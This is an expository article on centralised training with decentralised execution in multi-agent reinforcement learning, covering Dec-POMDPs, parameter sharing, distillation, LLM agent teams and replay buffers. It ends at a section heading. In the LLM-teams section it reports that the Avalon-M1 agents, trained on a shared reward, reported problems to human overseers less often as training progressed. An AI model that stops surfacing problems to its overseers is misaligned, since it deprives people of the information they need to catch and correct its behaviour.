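# Centralised training with decentralised execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what happens when agents join or leave

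## Cooperative agents that each see part of the world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a traffic signal or a unit in a computer game. In the cooperative form, the agents work as a team and receive one common reward. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common way to train such a team. During training, the algorithm may use information from all the agents. Afterwards, each agent chooses its actions using only its own observations.

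In a small warehouse, for example, three robots carry shelves to a delivery point. Each has a short-range sensor that covers only neighbouring floor squares, and each has five actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, lift or set down a shelf, and wait. Whenever any robot delivers a shelf that a customer has ordered, the whole team earns one point. Researchers use a very similar setting, the Robotic Warehouse benchmark, as a standard test. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) attributes its difficulty to shared aisles, congestion and robots getting in each other's way under partial observation.

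### Reinforcement learning with one agent

Suppose first that a single robot can see the whole warehouse. At each time step, the warehouse is in some state s, the robot takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the warehouse moves to a new state s′. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on s and a, the setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as one now. A value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s under a given policy. A Q-function Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that.

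An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy needs only to pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, estimates that function from experience. After each step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, built from the reward just received and the current estimate for the next state. Using one's own estimate of the next step as part of the learning target goes by the name of bootstrapping. With γ = 0.9 and later deliveries left aside, the action that completes a delivery comes to be worth 1, the action before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back along the aisle.

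Actor-critic methods separate the policy from the value estimate. The actor, today usually a neural network, gives a probability for each action. The critic estimates the value V(s) of each state. If r + γV(s′) is higher than V(s), the step went better than estimated, and the algorithm makes the chosen action more likely; if it is lower, the algorithm makes that action less likely. Only the actor chooses actions, so the critic can be discarded after training, and much of CTDE relies on this.

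### The Dec-POMDP

Three robots with short-range sensors break both assumptions, the single agent and the full view. The standard model for their situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is a finite set of agents, here the three robots. The model contains no event by which a robot joins or leaves this set.
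- S is the set of states. A state records where every robot and shelf is and which shelves customers want. A probability distribution b₀ gives the starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action **a** = (a₁, a₂, a₃).
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′. If two robots head for the same square, T settles which of them gets it.
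- R(s, **a**) is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, here the possible contents of the squares around it.
- O is the observation function: the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode, and γ is the discount factor. Authors usually need only one of the two.

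No robot sees the state s. Robot i chooses its actions using only its local history hᵢ, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that it takes action aᵢ given hᵢ. The joint policy is the product π₁(a₁ | h₁) · π₂(a₂ | h₂) · π₃(a₃ | h₃), so the robots choose independently given their histories. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the local policies with the highest expected return for the team.

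The history matters because a robot that found aisle 4 blocked ten steps ago can no longer sense the blockage. Some researchers define policies that use only the latest observation, and Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. In practice, a recurrent neural network condenses the history into an internal state that it carries from step to step.

The learning algorithm needs rewards to judge behaviour, but the policy does not take them as input, so a trained robot can work in a warehouse where no rewards are computed. Amato therefore distinguishes the algorithm from the agent. This distinction makes CTDE possible because the two need not have the same information.

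### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Suppose each robot's sensor reports only "free" or "blocked", and an episode lasts three steps. Each robot then has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible observation histories. A deterministic policy assigns one of five actions to each history, which gives 5⁷ = 78,125 policies per robot and about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ joint policies for the three robots. A fourth step raises the number of joint policies to about 2.8 × 10³¹.

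Counting policies shows only that brute force fails. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) went further and proved that the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. By comparison, solving an MDP was already known to be P-complete, and so possible in polynomial time, while the partially observable version with one controller (a POMDP) is PSPACE-complete. NEXP is the class of problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed right. Here the guess is a joint policy, which takes exponential time to write down, and the machine must then check its value. P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time method can solve the general problem.

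The problem is hard because information is scattered among the agents. If every robot sees the full state, a planner can solve one MDP over joint actions and give each robot its part of the solution. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the decentralised problem stays NEXP-complete even when the agents' combined observations reveal the state exactly, but no agent has all of them. Their proof builds a problem in which each of two agents learns the address of one square on an enormous board and must name a tile for it. The pair avoids a loss only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board, and neither knows which square the other received. The robots face a milder version of this difficulty, since what robot 1 should do at a blocked aisle depends on what robot 2 would do under each observation it might have.

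Some special cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identified classes of problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, including those where agents' movements and observations do not affect one another. Warehouse robots that block each other's way do not meet this independence condition. For most teams of practical size, the aim is therefore to learn a good joint policy, and designers must still choose what information each part of the system can use, and when.

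### Three arrangements of training and execution

In centralised training and execution (CTE), one controller receives the histories of all agents and picks the joint action. The team then acts as a single agent, so any single-agent method applies. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three robots with five actions each have 5³ = 125 joint actions, and eight have 5⁸ = 390,625. A plain Q-network would need an output for each joint action at every step. The number of possible joint observations grows in the same way.

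The Multi-Agent Transformer (Wen et al., 2022) gets round the first of these difficulties by choosing the agents' actions one after another, each conditioned on those before it. Eight robots with five actions each then require 8 × 5 = 40 evaluations instead of 5^8 = 390,625. But the robots still need a fast and reliable link to one another, or to the controller, for as long as they operate. According to *ACPO* (2026), a paper on training decentralised policies, this kind of central control does not suit many real systems, including power grids and traffic signals. Kraemer and Banerjee (2013), in *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans*, give the example of robots searching a disaster area, which have to spread out and go deep under rubble, where wireless signals may fail.

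Decentralised training and execution (DTE) is the opposite extreme. Each robot runs its own learning algorithm on its own actions and observations plus the team reward, and treats the other robots as part of the environment. Nothing grows exponentially with team size, and no laboratory training phase is necessary. The main difficulty is non-stationarity, meaning that the environment keeps changing from one robot's viewpoint because the others are also learning. Early in training, robot 2 moves at random and seldom enters aisle 2, so robot 1 finds that aisle quick and raises its value. When robot 2 discovers this too and starts using the aisle, robot 1's estimate becomes wrong, though the building has not changed. The other robots' random exploration also adds noise to the reward.

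*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that an independent learner faces an MDP, or a POMDP, of its own if and only if the other agents keep their policies fixed. When the others are learning too, convergence proofs for single-agent Q-learning therefore do not carry over, and Amato considers it an open question which assumptions would restore them. For independent policy-gradient learners, which adjust the policy directly, Peshkin and colleagues showed in 2000, however, that learning reaches a local optimum if all agents update at the same time on the same jointly generated experience, because their separate gradient steps then add up to a gradient step for the whole team.

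Independent agents can fail to coordinate even when their value estimates are perfect. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a wide aisle. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, so each robot correctly values left and right the same. Neither can predict from its own Q-function which side the other will pick, and if they choose differently they collide.

CTDE falls between the two. Each robot acts on its local history, as the Dec-POMDP requires, while the learning algorithm receives the histories, actions and observations of all the robots, and perhaps the true state as well. This needs a separate training phase, usually in a simulator, where this information is readily available. Researchers have never agreed on a formal definition. Amato counts a method as CTDE if it uses information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack during execution, and acknowledges that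 the boundary with DTE is unclear.

Extra information in training does not remove the limits on execution. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how much performance is lost when agents act separately. Each agent maintained one component of a four-component system, which was small enough for a conventional solver to compute a near-optimal central policy. When the system needed all four components, the decentralised methods fell short of that policy by 0.3% on average. When any one component was enough, the average shortfall was 10.3%, and the best method, an actor-critic with a central critic, still fell short by 6.3%. Redundancy plausibly hurts because the agents must tacitly agree on which component to keep in repair. The shortfalls reflect both the information agents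 lack when they act and failures of learning, and they come from very small systems. Still, the loss from acting separately evidently depends on how much the task requires agents to settle who does what.

### Where the idea came from

Economists studied how to plan a team's behaviour centrally and then let its members act separately in the 1950s, before reinforcement learning existed, as the theory of teams. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted to analyse organisations with the new tools of statistical decision theory and game theory, and began with a deliberately simple form of organisation. In a team decision problem, several decisions, which can each depend on different information, produce a single payoff. Radner and Marschak (1955), in *Team Decision Problems*, developed the mathematics in a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1962. Radner's best-known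 result, as *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* summarises it, is that when all the random quantities are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, some optimal set of decision rules is linear in what each member knows. Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved the general case NP-hard. These problems are static, and the Dec-POMDP added time. In the planning research around it, a central planner given the model still computed the joint policy, and the agents carried it out separately.

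Reinforcement learning at first dropped the central part. Early learners for Dec-POMDPs trained under the same restrictions they would face afterwards, and Kraemer and Banerjee argued that this was often needlessly hard. Actors rehearse with prompters and feedback that they will not have on stage. Robots, likewise, can train in a simulator, or in a laboratory where an overhead camera reports the hidden state and the other robots' actions. The agents must then wean themselves off the help. In their algorithm an agent first learns values for the fully visible problem, then learns Q(s, h, **a**), the value of a joint action given both the true state and its own history. At the same time it learns to predict the hidden items from the history, and averages them out:

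Q(h, a) = Σ P(s, a₋ | h) · Q(s, h, **a**),

where a₋ stands for the other agents' actions and the sum runs over all states and all such actions. The result depends only on what the agent will have when it acts. The method came close to the optimum on most of the small benchmark problems they tried, and in the journal version Kraemer and Banerjee (2016), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a rehearsal for decentralized planning*, added a proof that it converges in probability under certain conditions. It stored values for individual histories, though, and histories multiply quickly.

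Between 2016 and 2018, deep neural networks replaced the tables. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, reported that both fully centralised and fully independent training could produce a "lazy agent", one that contributes little while a teammate does the work. Their remedy, VDN, trains one value function per agent through a shared team value. QMIX (2018) combines the agents' value functions more flexibly. MADDPG (2017) and COMA (2018) are actor-critic methods in which only the critic receives every agent's information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CTDE as the dominant approach to cooperative problems and treats it as a design principle shared by many algorithms.

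## What is shared during training and what remains at execution

In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), training may use any information, provided that no agent needs it later to choose an action. For example, an overhead camera might report the position of every robot in a warehouse during training. At execution, each robot has only its network, its sensor and a memory of what it has observed and done. The method meets the CTDE condition if each robot still computes the same action probabilities from its own history when the camera is switched off. A network with an input that only the camera can supply would violate this condition.

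CTDE still has no formal definition, so the test follows the broad reading in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024). On this reading, agents must share something extra during training, or the method is simply decentralised training and execution (DTE). CTDE also needs a separate training phase (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*), so robots that have to learn while operating cannot use it.

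In symbols, the joint policy must be a product of local policies, and each factor may depend only on its own agent's history. It is easy to satisfy the first half and miss the second. Bhustali and colleagues describe a method, DCMAC, in which one actor network outputs a separate action distribution for each component of an engineering system:

π(**a** | **h**) = Π π(aₘ | **h**).

The outputs are separate, but the bold **h** is the joint history, so each component's action depends on every agent's observations. They therefore class the method as centralised execution. The classification depends on the input to each decision, regardless of how many networks produce the outputs.

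### An inventory

| Shared in training | Use | At execution |
|---|---|---|
| True state | Input to a critic or mixing network; labels for what an agent should infer | Discarded |
| Joint observations and histories | Input to a central critic | Discarded; each agent keeps its own history |
| Joint actions | Tell the critic what the whole team did | Discarded |
| Team reward | Learning signal for every agent | Discarded |
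| Other agents' policies | Predicting teammates' actions, or holding teammates fixed while one agent learns | Usually discarded; sometimes a frozen copy |
| Central critic | Estimates how good a situation or joint action is | Discarded |
| Mixing network | Combines the agents' values into a team value | Discarded; the per-agent value networks remain |
| Gradients | Carry the team's error back into each agent's network | Discarded |
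| Central teacher policy | Example for local policies to imitate | Discarded |
| Network parameters | One network learns from everyone's experience | Frozen copy in each agent |
| Messages between agents | Pass on observations or intentions | Still needed, unless training phases them out |
| Joint observation encoder | Turns all observations into one input for the policy | Still needed |

Some algorithms store the states, observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer, which the next section covers. The items discarded after training still affect the learned weights. A robot that trained with the camera may have learned that the delivery end of aisle 4 usually jams, and it can keep using that knowledge, but without the camera it cannot know where robot 2 is now.

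### One network for the whole team

Agents can share network parameters during training and keep them at execution. In parameter sharing, all agents use copies of one network. Each time step in the warehouse yields three observations and three actions, and the algorithm updates the single network on all of them. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) describes this as multiplying the training batch by the number of matching agents, which can make training shorter and more stable. After training, each robot runs its own copy without communicating with the others. If the robots continued learning, they would have to communicate to keep their copies the same, which is why Amato notes that agents cannot share parameters during decentralised online learning.

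The drawback of sharing one network is that agents with identical inputs get identical action probabilities. Suppose robots 1 and 2 stand on opposite sides of one free square, each sensor shows a free square ahead, and the team gains only if exactly one robot enters. If the shared network enters with probability p, exactly one robot enters with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. The usual remedy is to append an identifier to the observation, such as (1, 0, 0) for robot 1 and (0, 1, 0) for robot 2. The network can then learn that robot 1 enters and robot 2 waits, which succeeds every time. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one network, one replay buffer and an identifier in every stored observation, so that agents can take on different roles. Each robot always has its own number, so it can still use the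 identifier at execution. Amato notes that differing histories also lead agents to behave differently, but the robots in this example may have identical histories.

When agents share weights, one network still has to represent every role. According to *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025), this often doesn't matter for identical robots that keep a formation or plan paths, but it may be a critical limit for teams of differing robots. *CocoRNA* (2026), a system in which several agents jointly design an RNA molecule, was used for a small test of six training runs with different random seeds. Agents with shared weights did slightly worse than agents with separate ones, plausibly because their sub-tasks differ. Shared weights also spread mistakes. According to *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement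 Learning* (2026), all agents depend on a single optimisation pathway, so an update that follows from one robot's random exploration changes the behaviour of all three robots.

Maisonhaute and colleagues list similar agents as a requirement for parameter sharing, but Amato calls them the typical case and cites work on sharing parameters among agents whose actions and observations differ. For such agents, the designer must convert the inputs and outputs to a common format.

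### Cases at the boundary

Amato counts independent PPO (IPPO) as CTDE because implementations usually share parameters, so all agents' data train one actor and one critic. IPPO otherwise looks decentralised. It runs proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy, for each agent with a critic that receives only that agent's history. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) defines CTDE more narrowly, by a central critic that receives the joint state and actions during training only, which excludes IPPO. Amato's classification is right by the test used here. If IPPO and MAPPO, its counterpart with a central critic, both share weights, an experiment comparing them compares two kinds of centralised training and shows little about training without centralisation.

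Agents that learn in turns share even less. One agent learns while the others hold their policies fixed, so it faces a stationary problem, and then the next agent learns. If no agent can improve by changing its policy alone, the team has reached a Nash equilibrium. Researchers sometimes call such methods decentralised, but Amato counts them as CTDE because taking turns requires coordination that the agents will not have at execution. The equilibrium can be poor, as a game in *ACPO* illustrates. Two agents each choose A, B or C. They receive a reward of 5 for matching on A, 10 for B and 20 for C, and a penalty of 20 for any mismatch. If both start by choosing A with probability 0.6 and B and C with 0.2 each, the first learner expects 0.6 · 5 − 0.4 · 20 = −5 from A, −14 from B and −12 from C. It settles on A and the second agent follows. Neither can then gain by changing alone, although matching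 on C would give four times the reward.

Messages are harder to classify because agents need them to act. One solution is to treat sending a message as an action and a received message as an observation in the recipient's local history. The policy then has the form the Dec-POMDP requires, and the method is CTDE if training also used something else, such as a central critic. The channel must exist in the real warehouse, and how much it carries matters. Robots that broadcast every observation to all the others at every step, instantly and without error, all hold the joint history and can do whatever a central controller could. A few short messages between neighbours leave them far from that. Some methods let agents communicate in training and then reduce or remove the messages, which passes the test without special treatment.

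The Multi-Agent Transformer belongs with centralised training and execution (CTE) methods. *ACPO* notes that even its version with decentralised policies must encode the joint observations during both training and execution.

In *ACPO*, agents notionally decide one after another, and each takes account of how probable the earlier agents' actions are. Robot 2 can compute robot 1's probabilities without communication by running its own copy of robot 1's policy. This is exact only if both robots observe the same state. If their observations differ, robot 2 must approximate, because robot 1's choice depends on observations that robot 2 lacks. Using a stored copy still counts as decentralised execution, but the copy stays accurate only while robot 1 keeps the policy it had in training.

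### Splitting a central policy into local ones

Another approach, called distillation, first trains a central policy (the teacher) with all the information, then trains local policies (the students) to imitate it. Amato includes distillation in CTDE because the teacher is not used during execution. *ACPO* reserves the name CTDE for methods whose policies are already separate during training, and treats distillation as its own category. It also argues that a central teacher brings back, during training, the huge joint action space and the heavy communication of central control.

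Most central policies have no local equivalent. For example, suppose two robots must work together to lift one of two long shelves, one on the left and one on the right. The team earns one point if both robots go to the same shelf and a customer has ordered it.

First suppose that customers want both shelves. A central teacher policy can toss one coin and send both robots left or both right, so it always earns the point. Each student learns to go left half the time, as its teacher did, but the students toss separate coins and meet at the same shelf only half the time. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar example with three agents whose numbers must sum to 10. If the teacher's first agent picks 3 or 4 with equal probability and the others complete the sum, the students succeed 50% of the time. The loss in both examples comes from randomness that the teacher's agents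 share and the students don't, so a deterministic teacher avoids it. If the teacher always plays 4, 3, 3, for instance, the students can do the same and always succeed.

Now suppose that customers want only one shelf at a time, left or right equally often, and only robot 1's sensor shows which. The central policy still earns one point every time. Robot 2 has the same history in both cases, so it must go left with some fixed probability p, and the team earns at most ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. No teacher can raise this limit, and imitation can even lead to a lower score than learning without a teacher. Suppose there is also a third shelf that customers always want but that is worth only 0.8 points. Two robots that learn to act on their own histories can both choose this shelf and earn 0.8. The teacher never goes there because it can always earn 1, so students that copy it earn 0.5.

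Counting policies shows roughly how rare the exceptions are. With the three-step warehouse and the "free or blocked" sensors from the previous section, the three robots have about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ deterministic joint policies. A central controller receives one of eight joint observations at each step, so it has 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 joint histories. It can choose any of 125 joint actions for each history, which gives 125⁷³, or about 10¹⁵³, deterministic central policies. If every robot observes the full state, the two counts are equal.

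Some recent methods try to keep the central teacher policy from learning behaviour that the local student policies cannot reproduce. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains each local policy to reproduce the central policy's preferred action, then gradually lets the local policies collect some of the training data. At each step, a single random draw determines whether the whole team uses the central policy or the local ones. When estimating the value of the next step, the algorithm assumes with probability 0.5 that the local policies will act there, so the teacher learns to avoid situations that only a fully informed team could handle. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) trains a joint teacher and a central critic, uses the critic's values to guide the students as well, and returns only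 the strictly separate local actors.

Distillation can also produce smaller policies for limited hardware. In *KD-MARL* (2026), the teachers already have local policies, trained with the help of a central critic, and the smaller students learn from them. The students have no critic of their own. The teacher's frozen critic evaluates their actions during training and is not used at execution.

### Teams of language models

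Since 2025, several groups have trained teams of large language models (LLMs) on a joint reward. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, treat such a team as a Dec-POMDP. An observation is a text prompt and an action is a whole response, with messages counted as actions. The local history is the text in the agent's context window.

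The simplest methods share little beyond the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, MAGRPO, in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It trains several models that respond to their own prompts. The models attempt the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's return with the group average. If four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 2, training makes everything the agents wrote in the last attempt more likely and everything they wrote in the first less likely. MAGRPO has no critic. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), which builds on this method, explains that a central critic takes a lot of computation and is unstable at the scale of language models.

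Whole-attempt returns have high variance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, therefore added a critic that estimates the team's value from the joint history and is not used at execution. According to *History Matters* (2026), their comparison favours the central critic when tasks are long or rewards are sparse, while simpler methods can do well on short tasks with frequent rewards.

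Chen and colleagues also use a central critic. Each agent's language model has its own weights, but all agents use copies of one small recurrent network, which condenses what each agent has received into a belief about the task. During training, the algorithm corrects these beliefs using labels from the environment's hidden state and the partners' actual actions. The critic and the prediction outputs are discarded after training, but the recurrent network stays because its inputs are available to the agent while it acts. In Minecraft, web-search and tool-use tasks, the method did better than the plain central-critic version, especially over many turns.

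In other teams, all agents share the same weights and there is no critic. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MHGPO, a search pipeline in which one model plays three roles, rewriting the query, ranking the results and answering, and learns from the quality of the final answer. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) goes further, running a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists on one set of weights, with only their prompts and accumulated context to distinguish them. Every token the agents generate in an attempt receives the same advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than its group, and the algorithm does not estimate each agent's contribution.

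Even with so crude a signal, Zarov and colleagues found that the eight-specialist team beat the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average over all 16. The same organisational set-up lowered the scores of two models without this training on 12 of the 16. Much of the gain came from extra computation, since a single agent with an equal token budget recovered about four fifths of it. The team's clearer advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the time. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, instead froze the subordinate agents and trained only the coordinator, because credit for the outcome was ambiguous and training was unstable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* also cites evidence that group-based advantages become unstable unless the algorithm normalises them separately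 for each agent.

The trained team still depends on a message board and shared files, and any agent can open a teammate's complete record. Every agent could in principle consult the joint history, so the arrangement is close to what Maisonhaute and colleagues call the broad sense of CTE, where agents keep their autonomy but draw on centrally pooled information. In practice, each agent acts on what fits in its context window and receives messages only between turns.

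Sharing a single reward also means that agents are not trained in behaviour the reward omits. As training progressed, Avalon's agents still refused almost all harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they reported problems to human overseers less often. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training did not reward it, though they did not isolate the cause. The CEO can also hire and dismiss specialists during a task. A new specialist is another copy of the same weights with a new role description, so it needs no separate training before it starts work.

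## The central replay buffer

Many algorithms that train on joint information store past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly draw training samples from it, as single-agent deep Q-learning did earlier. Consecutive steps of an episode resemble each other, and a neural network learns more stably from a random mixture of steps than from a run of similar ones. Reusing each step also reduces the amount of new experience needed, which matters when the simulator is slow. In CTDE, the whole team can share one buffer, and each entry records what all the agents observed and did at the same moment.

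### What one entry holds

An entry for the three warehouse robots might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| State s | Positions of all robots and shelves, and the shelves customers want |
| Observations o₁, o₂, o₃ | Robot 1: delivery point ahead; robot 2: another robot ahead; robot 3: free square ahead |
| Joint action **a** | (forward, wait, turn left) |
| Team reward r | 1, because robot 1 delivered a shelf |
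| Next state and observations | The same items one step later |
| End-of-episode flag d | False |

Each entry in the buffer is a joint transition. According to Amato, VDN needs only the observations, actions and reward, while QMIX also needs the state for its mixing network. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG for agents with conflicting goals as well as for teams, so MADDPG's buffer has one reward per agent.

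The end-of-episode flag changes the learning target. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) gives the single-agent rule that once the episode has ended, the target is r alone, with no bootstrapping. If robot 1's delivery falls on the last step, the target is 1. If the episode continues, with an estimated next-state value of 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72. One flag covers the whole team, so an entry in this format cannot show that robot 2 alone has left.

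Robots with recurrent networks cannot learn from isolated entries. A recurrent network's internal state at step 40 depends on the previous 39 steps and on the network's weights at the time, so a stored copy goes out of date as the weights change. The buffer therefore usually holds whole episodes in order. Amato's version of VDN draws an episode, starts every agent with an empty history, and runs the current networks from the first step to the last, updating them along the way. Many implementations instead draw shorter sequences, of ten steps for example, which take less computation to process but omit earlier steps.

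Every entry contains all the agents' observations, so the buffer grows with the number of agents. According to *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), a buffer for 20 or more agents in a StarCraft-like game can fill the memory of a typical 10-gigabyte graphics card. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad also cite evidence from single-agent learning that a large buffer can make performance worse.

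### Why old records mislead separate learners

Now suppose that each robot learns separately from its own buffer. Robot 1 often has to carry a shelf through a narrow aisle that robot 2 also uses. Early in training, robot 2 gives way 90% of the time, and robot 1 makes its delivery. Later, robot 2 learns to go first and gives way only 10% of the time. If robot 1's buffer holds ten early attempts, typically nine will have a reward of 1 and one a reward of 0. Robot 1 will then value entering the aisle at 0.9, although the true value is now 0.1. The buffer doesn't show why, because it records neither robot 2's action nor its policy.

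The buffer keeps robot 1 averaging over every version of robot 2 that it covers, when robot 1 would otherwise gradually adjust to robot 2's new habits. Some early researchers therefore used short buffers of recent experience or turned replay off. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) tried two corrections in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to keep the benefits of replay.

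The first is an importance weight. When the algorithm stores a record, it also stores the probability with which the other agents chose their actions. When it later draws that record, it multiplies the learning error by

w = (probability of the others' actions under their current policies) / (probability recorded at the time).

Each record in which robot 2 gave way gets the weight 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The one record in which robot 2 went first gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted average reward over the ten records is then (9 · 0.11 · 1 + 1 · 9 · 0) / (9 · 0.11 + 9) = 0.1, which is the correct value now.

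In the example, one record out of ten carries 90% of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that record is sampled. With more teammates, the weights are products of the teammates' ratios and become more extreme. Two ratios of 0.11 give a weight of 0.012, and two ratios of 9 give 81. The correction is exact only if every agent observes the full state. Otherwise, what robot 1 can infer about the hidden state from its own history also depends on how its teammates used to behave. Foerster and colleagues found that part intractable to calculate and used the simple ratio as an approximation.

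### What changes when every action is on record

A central critic with access to the joint buffer doesn't need the weight. It estimates a value for each joint action, so the ten records teach it two separate facts: if robot 1 enters and robot 2 gives way, the reward is 1, and if robot 1 enters and robot 2 goes first, the reward is 0. Both stay true however often robot 2 now gives way. Lowe and colleagues put this argument at the centre of MADDPG. For any two sets of policies π and π′,

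Given the current state and every agent's action, the probability of the next state does not depend on the agents' policies:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁′, …, πₙ′).

A central replay buffer that stores the joint action with each transition therefore holds valid samples of the environment's dynamics even after the policies change from π to π′.

The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and all the robots' actions, not on the policies that chose them. If only robot 1's action is known, that probability, P(s′ | s, a₁), also depends on robot 2's policy.

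This argument covers only one step. The value of the next state still depends on how the team will act from there, so the learning target has to use next actions from the agents' up-to-date policies, as MADDPG's does (with slightly delayed copies), rather than those in the buffer. The argument also assumes that the critic receives the true state. If it receives only the robots' latest observations, a shelf may be blocking a corner that no robot can currently sense. The probability of that depends on where the robots used to leave shelves, and therefore on their old policies. The complete joint history would be enough in place of the state, because given everything that all the agents have observed and done, their policies add no information about the state.

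Recording the actions also does not change which situations the buffer contains. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* points out that a uniform sample from a replay buffer approximates the average distribution of situations across all past policies. The critic may therefore learn a lot about traffic jams that the team no longer gets into. The paper identifies this mismatch between old data and the current policy as a key source of instability in Q-learning, with one agent or many.

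### Weights against fingerprints in StarCraft

The second correction that Foerster and colleagues proposed leaves the old records unchanged and gives the network their age as an input. In principle, a separate learner's problem would become stationary if its value function took the teammates' policies as an input, but those policies are neural networks with far too many weights for this. The buffer, however, contains only records from the sequence of policies that the team went through during training, so a label that places each record in that sequence is enough. Their label, or fingerprint, consists of the training iteration and the exploration rate (the probability of taking a random action) when the record was made. After training, each agent can hold both numbers at their final values, so it needs no outside information to act.

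They tested both corrections on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with three or five marines on each side. A separate agent controlled each marine on one team, and the game's own AI controlled the enemy. Each agent observed only the area around its marine. The reward was the damage the team inflicted, plus the team's remaining health at the end. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 100% to 2% over 1,500 of them. Some agents had feed-forward networks, which use only the latest observation, and others had recurrent ones. The experimenters limited the importance weights to between 0.01 and 2. In the aisle example, cutting the weight of 9 to 2 would give an estimate of 0.33 instead of 0.1, so the limit improves stability but biases estimates towards old behaviour.

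Replay without correction beat no replay in every setting, evidently because agents without a buffer overfitted to the narrow range of behaviour left once exploration had faded. Fingerprints greatly improved the feed-forward agents. Importance weights helped them only slightly, and using both corrections was no better than using fingerprints alone. As exploration faded, the agents' policies became almost deterministic, so the current teammates would hardly ever choose most of the old actions. Most weights fell to roughly the exploration rate or below, and few records still contributed much to learning.

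The corrections helped recurrent agents less. Fingerprints still helped in the five-marine battles, but neither correction helped in the three-marine ones. A recurrent agent can often infer the age of a record without a label, since an episode in which its allies move at random must come from early in training. Foerster and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear model to the internal states of recurrent networks trained without fingerprints, and the model predicted the exploration rate reasonably well. Two small battles in one game are a narrow test, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still recommends storing a fingerprint and adds the policy version as another possible label.

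### Agents that lend each other experience

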